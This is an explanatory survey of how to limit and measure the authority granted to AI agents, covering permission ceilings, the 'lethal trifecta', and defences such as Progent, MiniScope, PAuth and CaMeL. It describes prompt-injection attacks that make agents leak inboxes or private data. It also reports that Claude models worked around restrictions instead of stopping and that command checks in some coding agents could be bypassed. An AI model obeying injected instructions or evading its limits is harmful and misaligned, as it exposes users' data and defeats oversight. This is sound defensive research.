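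Deployers can make failures nearly harmless by rehearsing. Shi and colleagues restore the project to its original state before each run, so that a later run can't benefit from an earlier one or inherit its damage. This is easy with a copy of a code repository but much harder when the task involves customers, payments or another company's service. The deployer then has to build a realistic imitation or accept that each trial has consequences.

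### No theorem gives the grant in advance

For some private methods, an analyst can put α into a theorem and solve for ε before looking at the data. No known formula gives an agent's success rate from its permissions, and that rate also depends on the model, its instructions, the wording of the tool descriptions and the services it uses. The theorems for private methods are so conservative that the best accuracy-first methods also rely on testing, so the lack of a theorem for agents matters less than it might seem.

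Deployers can sometimes prove a weaker claim, that a task is possible or impossible under a given set of permissions. *Permission Denied* (2026) evaluates coding agents under strict security policies and first checks whether each task is still possible. The researchers replay the benchmark's own solution under the strictest policy and, if that fails, try to write one that complies. A working solution proves that the permissions can be enough. If the policy forbids an action that the task requires, no agent can succeed, and the task is "blocked by design". Neither result shows how often a particular agent will succeed.

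The tests are also less conclusive for agents. An analyst's accuracy target concerns one fixed dataset, so a model that passes is accurate enough on that data, except with a failure probability the analyst chose in advance. But a deployer's p₀ concerns future tasks, which may differ from the test tasks. Shi and colleagues also warn that if an agent fails without a permission, that doesn't prove it needed the permission, since it may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time.

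### One percentage point can decide the grant

Suppose a deployer wants an agent to fix reported software faults and tests four grants of authority, each of which includes the one before. The numbers are invented.

| Grant | Success rate | Smallest sufficient grant when p₀ is |
|---|---|---|
| Issue reading | 40% | 40% or lower |
| Code reading added | 70% | Above 40%, up to 70% |
| Code writing added | 92% | Above 70%, up to 92% |
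| Administration added | 93% | Above 92%, up to 93% |

The agent needs write access if p₀ is anywhere from 71% to 92%, but at 93% it needs administration, which lets it change the repository's settings and decide who else can use it. An analyst rarely faces such a jump, because ε can change in much smaller steps than permissions can. In the theorem for ridge regression, ε is inversely proportional to α, so tightening α from 0.050 to 0.049 raises ε by only 2%.

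The extra percentage point may be due to chance, since a deployer would need thousands of runs with each grant to distinguish 92% from 93% reliably. A deployer who insists on 93% could give the agent administrative access because of a lucky batch of tests.

So it matters who sets p₀. Shi and colleagues require that the tests for success be independent of the instruction file under examination. Otherwise the file could define uploading an archive as part of the task, and the agent would then need permission to upload it to pass the tests. For the same reason, whoever requests the permissions shouldn't also set the required success rate.

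A product team may inflate the performance requirement even when it acts in good faith. Users complain when tasks fail, but surplus authority draws no complaints until somebody exploits it. The team benefits from a higher p₀ and may never notice the extra authority it requires. Ligett and colleagues describe a similar attitude among companies that work with private data, for which privacy "(while desirable) may not be the overriding concern". A team can also inflate the requirement without changing p₀, by adding duties to the task that require a broader grant.

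A deployer can guard against this by fixing p₀ before seeing the test results and basing it on how much harm a failure would do. If failed repairs just return to a human programmer's queue, the deployer would find it hard to justify requiring 93% rather than 92%. A requirement that is too low or too narrow also causes problems. If the tests leave out something users need, a necessary permission can look unnecessary.

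Someone who sees the whole table will probably ask whether one more point of performance is worth administration rights. The question is sensible, but it weighs performance against authority, and the performance-first order was supposed to settle performance beforehand. A deployer may need to revisit p₀ when lowering it slightly would remove a dangerous permission.

### Without a ceiling, safety has no floor

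A deployer who puts performance first agrees in advance to whatever authority the target requires. If only administration reaches 93%, the agent gets administration. If the target required unrestricted access to the company's bank account, the agent would get that too. This is the main objection to the performance-first order, and it also applies to Ligett and colleagues' original algorithm, which gives up privacy altogether if every level on its list fails.

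The objection is stronger for agents, because an attacker can influence what the task appears to need. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* points out that a system infers an agent's needs from the agent's own state and plan. An attacker who changes the state changes the inferred needs, and a system that simply followed them would grant authority "on the attacker's say-so".

The reply is to put a ceiling on the agent's authority, as differential privacy researchers have done by capping ε and, in Rogers and colleagues' case, by setting an overall privacy budget. In Räisä and colleagues' main experiment, the search stops at the end of its list whether or not it has met the accuracy target.

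Parkinson and colleagues have an organisation's security team set a ceiling on an agent's authority. The system checks each request against the ceiling before calculating any cost, so no budget can permit a request that exceeds it. They recommend that the ceiling exclude any authority whose misuse can't be undone, or that the agent need approval each time it uses that authority. In the invented example, a ceiling that excludes administration has no effect when p₀ is 90%, and the agent gets write access. When p₀ is 93%, no grant meets the performance requirement within the ceiling, and the deployer should not use the agent for the task.

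Declining has to be a real option. When a task is blocked by design, a better prompt or a stronger model won't help, so people will press to raise the ceiling. The ceiling gives little protection if the team that wants the agent can raise it after every failure. The ceiling and p₀ therefore need different owners, and a deployer who decides to accept 92% should record that as a change to the requirement.

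This reply is a large concession to the authority-first order, because the ceiling is set before performance is considered and takes priority when the two conflict. Authority therefore comes first for irreversible or catastrophic actions. The performance-first order governs only the choices that the ceiling leaves open, and its benefit there depends on p₀. If the ceiling excludes administration, an authority-first deployer would grant write access to get the best performance available. A performance-first deployer would also grant it if they needed 90%, but would withhold it if 70% were enough.

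The ceiling also brings back an easier version of the question that made the authority-first order awkward, which is how much authority is too much. The deployer only has to name what the agent must never be able to do, instead of the right amount of authority for every task. But a badly chosen ceiling blocks useful work. For example, Parkinson and colleagues' rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel would stop an agent that had read public comments from moving private code into a public repository, even at the owner's request. The owner would have to approve an exception, or have a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

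## How can the size of a grant be measured?

When neither of two grants contains the other, a deployer who wants to minimise A(g) needs a measure of size to choose between them. The simplest measures can rank a dangerous grant as smaller than a harmless one.

### Counts and levels

Tools are the easiest thing to count, but their number is a poor measure of a grant's size. By that measure, an agent with one tool that runs any command on a company server has a smaller grant than an agent with twenty tools that each look up a different public timetable. Counting connected services is no better. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a single connection was enough for the 2025 GitHub attack.

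A deployer could instead rank permissions by level, with reading at the bottom, then writing, then administering. This works within one repository if each level includes the one below. It fails across resources, because it ranks reading a mailbox below writing to a scratch file, even though reading the mailbox can do more harm. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, notes that an agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

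A tool that only reads the web can also send information out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to the site that hosts it, and an attacker can tell the agent to put stolen text in that address. Willison says that loading an image, or giving the user a link to click, can leak data the same way.

### Permission and authority

Both measures are based on permissions, but the deployer cares about what the agent can cause. Mark Miller developed this distinction in his work on object capabilities, an approach to security in which a program can use something only if it holds a reference to it.

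Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of Alice, who has permission to read a password file, and Bob, who doesn't. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies, Bob has the authority to read the file, though no list of permissions shows it. His authority depends on Alice's permissions and on how she behaves.

They also compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the user gives the program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs at least all of the user's authority over files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens the two files and passes only those to the program. On an ordinary system the program still runs with the user's full authority, but it would work just as well without it.

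The task and the result are the same in both cases, so the smallest sufficient grant depends on the tool's design. An agent that receives a repository's name and a broad token is like "cp". If the agent needs the broad token, its deployer may be able to shrink the grant by changing the tool. Miller and Shapiro note that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two are very different.

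A program's behaviour can also reduce the authority it passes on. If Alice were a short program that gave out only user names, Bob could learn the names but not the rest of the file. Looking only at who can reach what gives an upper limit on Bob's authority, and taking Alice's code into account gives a tighter one. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these limits formally. When estimating an agent's authority, a deployer can reasonably rely on fixed code, such as a mail tool that sends only to the user's own address, but not on the model's good behaviour.

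*AuthorityLens* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents by measuring outcomes instead of permissions. The study lists 599 outcomes in areas such as files, networks, identity and software delivery, and identifies which groups of participants can jointly cause each one. It compares 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. On this view, a control reduces authority only if it removes a route to an outcome or adds a participant to the routes that remain. If an agent needs approval to use its delete tool but can delete the same file with an unchecked command, the approval rule hasn't reduced its authority. The study found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode. The list doesn't measure how much worse one outcome is than another, so somebody has to weight the outcomes before they can be added up to a single A(g).

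### Rights that an agent might acquire later

Permissions can also change during a task, for instance when an agent shares a file or creates an account. Surapani and colleagues call it "authority drift" when the permission in effect at a tool becomes broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than what the deployer originally granted. A deployer would like to know in advance how far authority could drift.

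*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no general method can answer the "safety" question, which asks whether any sequence of commands, from a given set of starting permissions, can give a user or program a particular right to an object that it didn't already have. The paper represents permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

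Their proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer:

- Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape and owns the next subject, which keeps the cells in order.
- The rights that a subject holds over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's current state.
- Each command carries out one step of the computation, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

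The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary permission system is safe.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can ever get a particular right over a particular object, which is the version of the problem closest to a deployer's concern.

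Safety is decidable for some restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs just one basic operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In these systems, a single command can't both create a file and record who owns it. Safety is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the system. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976, presented a specific system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* state that the general problem remains undecidable even if deletions are forbidden and rights can only be added.

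Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take the theorem to mean that nobody can calculate safety. Harrison and colleagues had themselves stressed that one can still prove a particular system safe. A deployer can avoid the problem even more simply by fixing the agent's permissions for the length of the task and withholding every operation that creates identities or passes on rights. The permissions then can't grow unless someone else changes them, but the deployer still has to estimate what the agent can do with them.

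That estimate also has limits. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that when a language model is connected to a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With bounded memory and running time, the problem becomes decidable but is still PSPACE-complete. These theorems rule out a method that predicts every agent's behaviour exactly, but an upper limit on what an agent can do may be easy to find. An agent on a machine with no connection to any other can't upload a file, whatever program it runs. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, a cautious analysis can return a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and the deployer wants a "no" for the outcomes that matter most. *SoK* therefore goes too far when it concludes, from a similar argument, that nobody can quantify an agent's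 risk in advance.

### Dangerous combinations

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a "lethal trifecta" of three properties, the same three that Parkinson and colleagues' rule keeps out of a single session:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

A prompt injection can make an agent with all three properties send private data to an attacker, because models can't reliably separate their user's instructions from those in the content they process. If the deployer removes any one of the properties, this kind of theft fails.

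The authority in a grant therefore can't be measured by scoring each permission separately and adding up the scores. Web access adds little to an agent that can see only public timetables, but it completes the trifecta for one that reads its user's mailbox, so no fixed score for web access is right for both.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

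- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Meta's example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can drop A by letting the bot process only mail from trusted senders, or drop B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer can also drop C by letting the bot write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

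C is broader than Willison's third property because it includes changing state as well as sending data. But in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the pair of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if an attacker's text controls what it changes. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

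The rule sorts grants into only eight combinations. An agent that can read one person's calendar and an agent that can read a hospital's entire patient database both have property B. The rule is therefore too coarse to find the smallest sufficient grant, but it can be part of a ceiling because a deployer can check it without scoring anything.

More recent products differ on whether the deployer has to remove one of the properties. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outbound requests ChatGPT can make but doesn't remove injected instructions from the content it reads. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison approved of this because the restriction doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In August Anthropic reported a test of its coding agent in "auto mode", which checks actions automatically instead of asking the user. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic,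 made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack he thought could still work, in which the agent follows a project's test instructions and runs a malicious package.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, although it would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% even if every attempt were independent. It also measures the probability of harm rather than the agent's authority. An agent that has all three properties can still cause the leak even if it resists every known attack, so its resistance lowers the probability of harm without changing A(g). A deployer needs both figures because a new attack can suddenly change the probability.

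### Scoring a run against its task

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, use a more detailed measure that scores every action from 0 to 1 on six components of authority: changing state, executing code, reaching outside the environment, accessing secrets, breadth of effect, and persistence after the operation ends. Software assesses each action before it runs and again from its observed effects, and keeps the higher score on each component. The score for a whole run, z_run, consists of the highest score that any action received on each component.

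Each task x has a "sufficient-authority envelope", z_req(x), which sets how much of each component the task may use. The excess is

> Δ = max(z_run − z_req(x), 0), taken separately for each component

Suppose an agent has to read a bug report and suggest a patch without changing anything, but it edits the code and opens a file of passwords. With invented scores, the calculation is:

| Component | Envelope | Run | Excess |
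|---|---|---|---|
| Changing state | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Executing code | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accessing secrets | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Breadth of effect | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent gets no credit for executing less code than it was allowed to. A blocked attempt still counts, because it shows what the agent tried to do.

This formula measures the authority an agent uses, not the authority it holds. If an agent has an administrator's token but only reads the bug report, its excess is zero, although an attacker who hijacked it could do far more. The formula also treats each component separately, so it can miss a dangerous combination. If a task requires reading a secret and contacting an outside service, a run that sends the secret to that service may have zero excess. Tu and Tu use additional checks on the final state and on forbidden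 reads to catch some of these cases.

They used the measure to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,500 synthetic tasks. The reward gave a weight of 0.60 to completing the task and 0.20 to gathering enough evidence. It subtracted penalties for excess authority, with a weight of 0.20, and for blocked actions, with a weight of 0.75. "Safe success" meant completing the task with enough evidence, leaving the environment in the right state and staying within the envelope.

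On 500 held-out tasks, safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48% after training. Most of that gain came from competence. The share of attempts the model completed, including those that exceeded their envelopes, rose from about 69% to 99%, while the share completed with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. Tu and Tu chose it by comparing the runs on a subset of the held-out tasks, where the three scored 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%.

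The effect was much weaker outside Tu and Tu's own environment. ToolPrivBench tests whether an agent picks a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, including after the weaker one fails temporarily. The trained model picked the more powerful tool in 45.0% of 544 scenarios and the untrained model in 45.2%, a difference that was not significant. On part of another benchmark, FORTIS, training reduced over-privileged choices from 43.3% to 40.7%, a small but significant change. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and its rate on that benchmark fell to 38.1%. An explicit instruction to use the least privilege lowered the rate further, to 26.7%. Training seems to have reduced over-privileged choices mainly in situations similar to the training tasks.

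The excess formula compares a run with an envelope, which is someone's estimate of the authority the task needs. If the envelope is too generous, the agent can use more authority than necessary and still score zero for excess. Tu and Tu acknowledge that the components, weights and envelopes may not be completely correct, and coding agents wrote most of the tasks under human supervision.

### Agents that influence one another

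Measuring each agent separately can miss what several agents can do together. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to screen for such groups before deployment.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments, teams and individual resources. The "blast radius" between two actions a and b is

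> d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity weight from 1 to 2. If the two actions concern the same resource, the distance is zero. In Parisel's example, two sensitive resources in different Finance teams have a blast radius of about 0.05. For one in Finance and one in Engineering, which belong to the same division, it is about 0.22, and for resources in different divisions it is 0.875.

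Parisel next builds a graph of which agents can influence which. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can message each other, provided that the distance between their actions reaches a chosen threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it, or any agent it can reach along the arrows, can do. A system passes if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set budget, somebody has authorised every arrow, and no group of agents has a forbidden combination of powers.

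In one of Parisel's cases, a payments agent writes wire transfers and puts approvals in a signing queue. A release agent reads that queue and a software release manifest in Engineering. Under the policy, an approval in the queue can unlock the manifest. The budget is 0.5, and neither agent exceeds about 0.22, even when the payments agent's total includes everything the release agent can do. The analysis still flags the pair, because the payments agent can both influence the release agent and approve its access. Someone who reviewed the two permission lists separately could easily miss this.

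The theory has not been tested in the field. Parisel applies it to an invented company and leaves for future work how to set the thresholds and how often the flags are right. People also have to supply the tree, the sensitivity weights and a list of what each approval unlocks. The method assumes that an agent that influences another can use all of the other's powers, so it may flag many harmless arrangements in a company whose agents share a lot of files.

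Blast radius can also miss obvious dangers, because it measures how far apart resources are and doesn't account for what an agent does to them. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero. An isolated agent whose only permission is to delete the company's main customer database would have a blast radius of zero, the lowest possible score.

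## How is a grant cut to fit one task?

Suppose the user of the GitHub assistant asks once more for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The assistant has about 40 tools and needs two of them. To fit the grant to this task, the deployer's software has to do four things:

1. Derive a policy from the request. This one would allow the two tools that list and read issues, only in the named repository, and block every other call.
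2. Issue a credential no broader than the policy, such as a token that can only read issues in that repository.
3. Compare each tool call with the policy before it runs.
4. Withdraw the credential when the task ends.

The policy should be set before the agent reads any issues, because strangers can write them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design for coding agents in which software turns a predicted grant into a ceiling for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. If the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the same ceiling limits the sub-agent's authority.

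A credential can cover a single action rather than the whole task. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system in which the agent needs a signed token for each action. In its banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. The recipient also has to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, so an account number that appears only in a retrieved document won't work. Issuing or checking a token takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so a deployer can't cite speed as a reason to give the agent standing access.

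### Why the check sits outside the model

Writing the limits into the model's instructions is not a reliable substitute for the third step, because a model can break a limit while pursuing its assigned task, as well as when an attacker redirects it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

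Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published a month earlier, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around its limits. This gives the limits priority over performance, as a ceiling does. But the rule only describes how a model should behave, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A check in separate code works whether or not the model has learned the rule.

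Surapani and colleagues argue that this check belongs at every tool call, because one broad approval at the start can't cover what the agent later decides to do. They base this on "complete mediation", another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which requires a system to check every access. Popular agent software often doesn't check every call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let a developer choose which tools the model can use but don't authorise each call with its actual arguments, so an agent given a payment tool for one invoice could use it to pay anyone.

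### Progent: automatic narrowing, approved widening

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) introduced Progent, which checks both the tool and the arguments in each call an agent makes. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions, such as allowing Slack messages only to "alice". Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.

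Some requests don't reveal what the task will need. In Shi, He and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an email:

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the policy | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Yes |
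| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow Slack messages to "alice" only | No |
| A hidden instruction in one email asks for the inbox to go to an outside address | Allow sending email | Yes |

After a tool call, a language model can propose a new policy P′ to replace the current policy P. Write A(P) for the set of calls that P allows. An SMT solver, a program that settles certain logical questions exactly, then tests whether

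> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy takes effect automatically if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Otherwise, a person or a preset rule must approve it. An injected instruction may mislead the model that writes the policies, but it can't widen the grant without approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in task success. The agent was GPT-4o. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the software automatically approved every widening of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The initial policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a good first guess about what the task needed. The solver's guarantee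 matters when the approver is willing to refuse widenings, and a careful human reviewer reduced attack success to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were widenings, so that reviewer would have few to read.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a larger drop in task completion when they ran Progent's released code on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% under attack, compared with about 81% and 73.61% for the unprotected agent. They attribute the drop to rules that allowed only the argument values the policy-writing model had predicted. AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks without an attack and 74.88% under attack, and it reduced attack success from 45.63% to 5.09%. With the newer GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced attack success from 33.23% to zero, and task completion under attack barely changed.

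A rival team ran this comparison, with one run per setting. The team also wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, while Progent had to generate its own. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether a human or a machine wrote the policies.

### MiniScope: the cheapest permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already define, instead of having a language model choose the permissions. OAuth is the standard that lets a person authorise one application to use their account in another, and each scope allows a set of operations. MiniScope takes these sets from each service's documentation and ranks one scope above another if the first allows everything the second does and more.

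The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A solver then chooses scopes so as to

> minimise the total cost of the chosen scopes, with every planned call covered by at least one of them

A scope's breadth is the number of operations it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more operations than necessary. Suppose that two calls each have their own scope of four operations, with no overlap, and that a third scope of six operations covers both calls. Choosing call by call allows eight operations, while the solver chooses the third scope and allows six. Choices between scopes are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

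MiniScope shows the user any new scopes the plan needs. The user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. Permissions granted for the session expire when it ends. The agent never receives the user's real credentials. It gets a session token, and a separate checker adds the credentials to permitted calls.

Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that reads an email to answer it. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, so the agent's plan now includes sending and deleting. MiniScope then prompts the user to grant full access to Gmail. The user can stop the attack by refusing, but has to notice that the deletion is unexpected, and refusing also blocks the legitimate reply.

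The evaluation used synthetic requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It measured how small the grants were, how long they took to compute and how often the user had to confirm them, but not attack success or task completion. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to running time. The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Its tools only read emails, but its scopes also allowed changing and deleting them.

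MiniScope comes closest to computing a minimal grant, but the grant is minimal only for the plan that an untrusted agent wrote. Xu also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether several grants could tie for the lowest score. In Xu's BigQuery example, the scoring rule would prefer a smaller grant that includes write access over a larger read-only one. Zhu and colleagues allow for other scoring rules, but someone has to supply them.

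### PAuth: checking amounts and recipients

An OAuth scope can let an agent transfer money, but it can't say "$100 to Bob". PAuth, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, makes the user's signed task text the authorisation, and each service works out for itself which calls the task implies. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of the user's Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

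1. A language model on Chase's server translates the task into a short program. It sees the task text and the tool descriptions but no outside data, so an injected web page can't influence it.
2. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer. This "slice" sets the recipient as Citi and the amount as a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, on condition that the balance is above $1,000.
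3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the value and how Citi produced it.
4. The agent requests a transfer of $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, calculates the amount from the slice and accepts the call.

If the agent requests $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. The user doesn't have to approve the correct payment separately, and the agent keeps no general permission to transfer money afterwards.

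Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 adversarial calls. These calls changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't require, or skipped a condition. When the tasks were fully specified, PAuth authorised all 100 runs without a question and blocked every adversarial call.

"Blocked" here means that the user is asked to approve the call. A careless user could still approve it, so the result isn't directly comparable with an attack rate of zero. The researchers also wrote the adversarial calls themselves instead of attacking a live agent. The result therefore doesn't depend on how persuasive an injection is, but it covers only the kinds of deviation they thought of.

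PAuth lets a call through only if it matches a rule, so errors tend to cause extra questions for the user. The language model's translation is the only step that can vary from run to run. If it leaves out a payment or gets the amount wrong, the agent's correct call won't match, and the user gets an unnecessary question. A mistaken rule would silently let an attacker's call through only if it matched that call's tool and arguments, which is very unlikely when the arguments are account numbers and exact amounts.

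The argument is weaker for settings with only a few possible values, such as making a file public or private. It also doesn't cover misunderstandings that the agent and the server share. If both read "next Friday" as the wrong date, the rule will match the wrong booking and no one will be asked about it. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, and in their tests all four language models correctly translated every task they received.

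Vague tasks require the user's approval more often. With the original AgentDojo wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without approval and 29 required it, while PAuth still blocked all 634 adversarial calls. One vague task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, using details from a message. A server can't work out the colleague's details or the channels from the task text, so it inserts a placeholder that no real value can match. The refined version of the task gave the colleague's name and email address and listed the two channels.

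An agent can look up such details first and submit a more specific task for the user to sign. That avoids the later question, but the user must then spot any false address taken from a file an attacker edited. PAuth also requires each participating service to read the user's task and run a language model on it, which cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests. An organisation can run a trusted intermediary for services that don't take part.

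### Causal gating: hiding tools until the task needs them

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, restrict which tools the agent can call at each step. Each tool has a contract that lists what it needs, what it produces, its risk and any facts that must authorise it. Software searches for a chain of tools from the current state to the goal with the lowest score:

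> score = number of tools + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4, and the deployer sets λ. The agent gets only the next tool in the chain. If that tool is risky, it stays hidden until a trusted step has established the fact that authorises its use. An agent answering an email can't use the sending tool until the recipient is confirmed. If the task is only to summarise the email, the sending tool never appears.

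The test used 182 simulated office tasks and 240 injection attempts. A scripted agent followed every injected instruction it had the tool for. All the attacks succeeded when the agent had every tool, 25% succeeded when it had only the next useful tool with no risk check, and none succeeded under full gating. The agent completed every task in all three cases. When seven language models replaced the scripted agent, high-risk calls also fell from 25% to zero, and the models still completed every task that needed a risky tool.

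These uniform results mostly follow from the design. No model can call a tool that the software withholds, and the 25% equals the share of the 80 stress-test tasks that contained a risky shortcut. The protection fails if injected text can forge an authorising fact. The benchmark's facts can also be weak evidence of consent, since reading an email counts as approval to delete it. Once a tool is available, gating doesn't restrict its arguments, so an attacker could still try to change the text of an authorised email.

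Lowering λ to 0.5 reduced task success to 89%, because the software chose risky shortcuts that it wasn't authorised to take. At λ = 2 it took the longer authorised route and completed every task.

### CaMeL: separating control from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. One language model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a restricted Python program (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted material such as emails and web pages. Its output can fill in the program's variables but can't add a step. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

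For the GitHub request, the first model would make its plan before any issue text entered the system. The plan would be to list the issues, read them and summarise them. A malicious issue could then distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that opened a private repository.

An attacker could still change a value, such as the address that a correctly planned step sends a file to. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a policy. The policy could, for example, block sending a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

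*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a modest loss of performance and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Shi, He and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and lowers task success. The to-do list is hard for CaMeL because the steps are in an email that the planning model can't read. Progent can handle it by widening the policy, but someone then has to approve the wider grant.

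### Choosing permissions from the task description

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposed a simpler way to fit a grant to a task. Software would grant a permission only if it falls within a fixed ceiling for the user's department, a classifier predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and granting it would not create a combination prohibited by rules derived from company policy.

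Noyan evaluated this design in September 2026 on 600 synthetic requests from an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on 500 requests and tested on the other 100. It performed about as well overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model given six examples, with scores of 0.881 and 0.886 on a measure that combines missed and surplus permissions. Noyan concludes that the component setting the grant doesn't have to become more capable as the agent does.

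The prohibitions added no measurable benefit on top of the ceiling and the classifier. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the prohibitions cut three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. A rule against combining permissions is too broad when each permission covers a whole type of tool. It blocks an agent that reads a public price list and emails a customer as well as one that reads salary records and emails a stranger.

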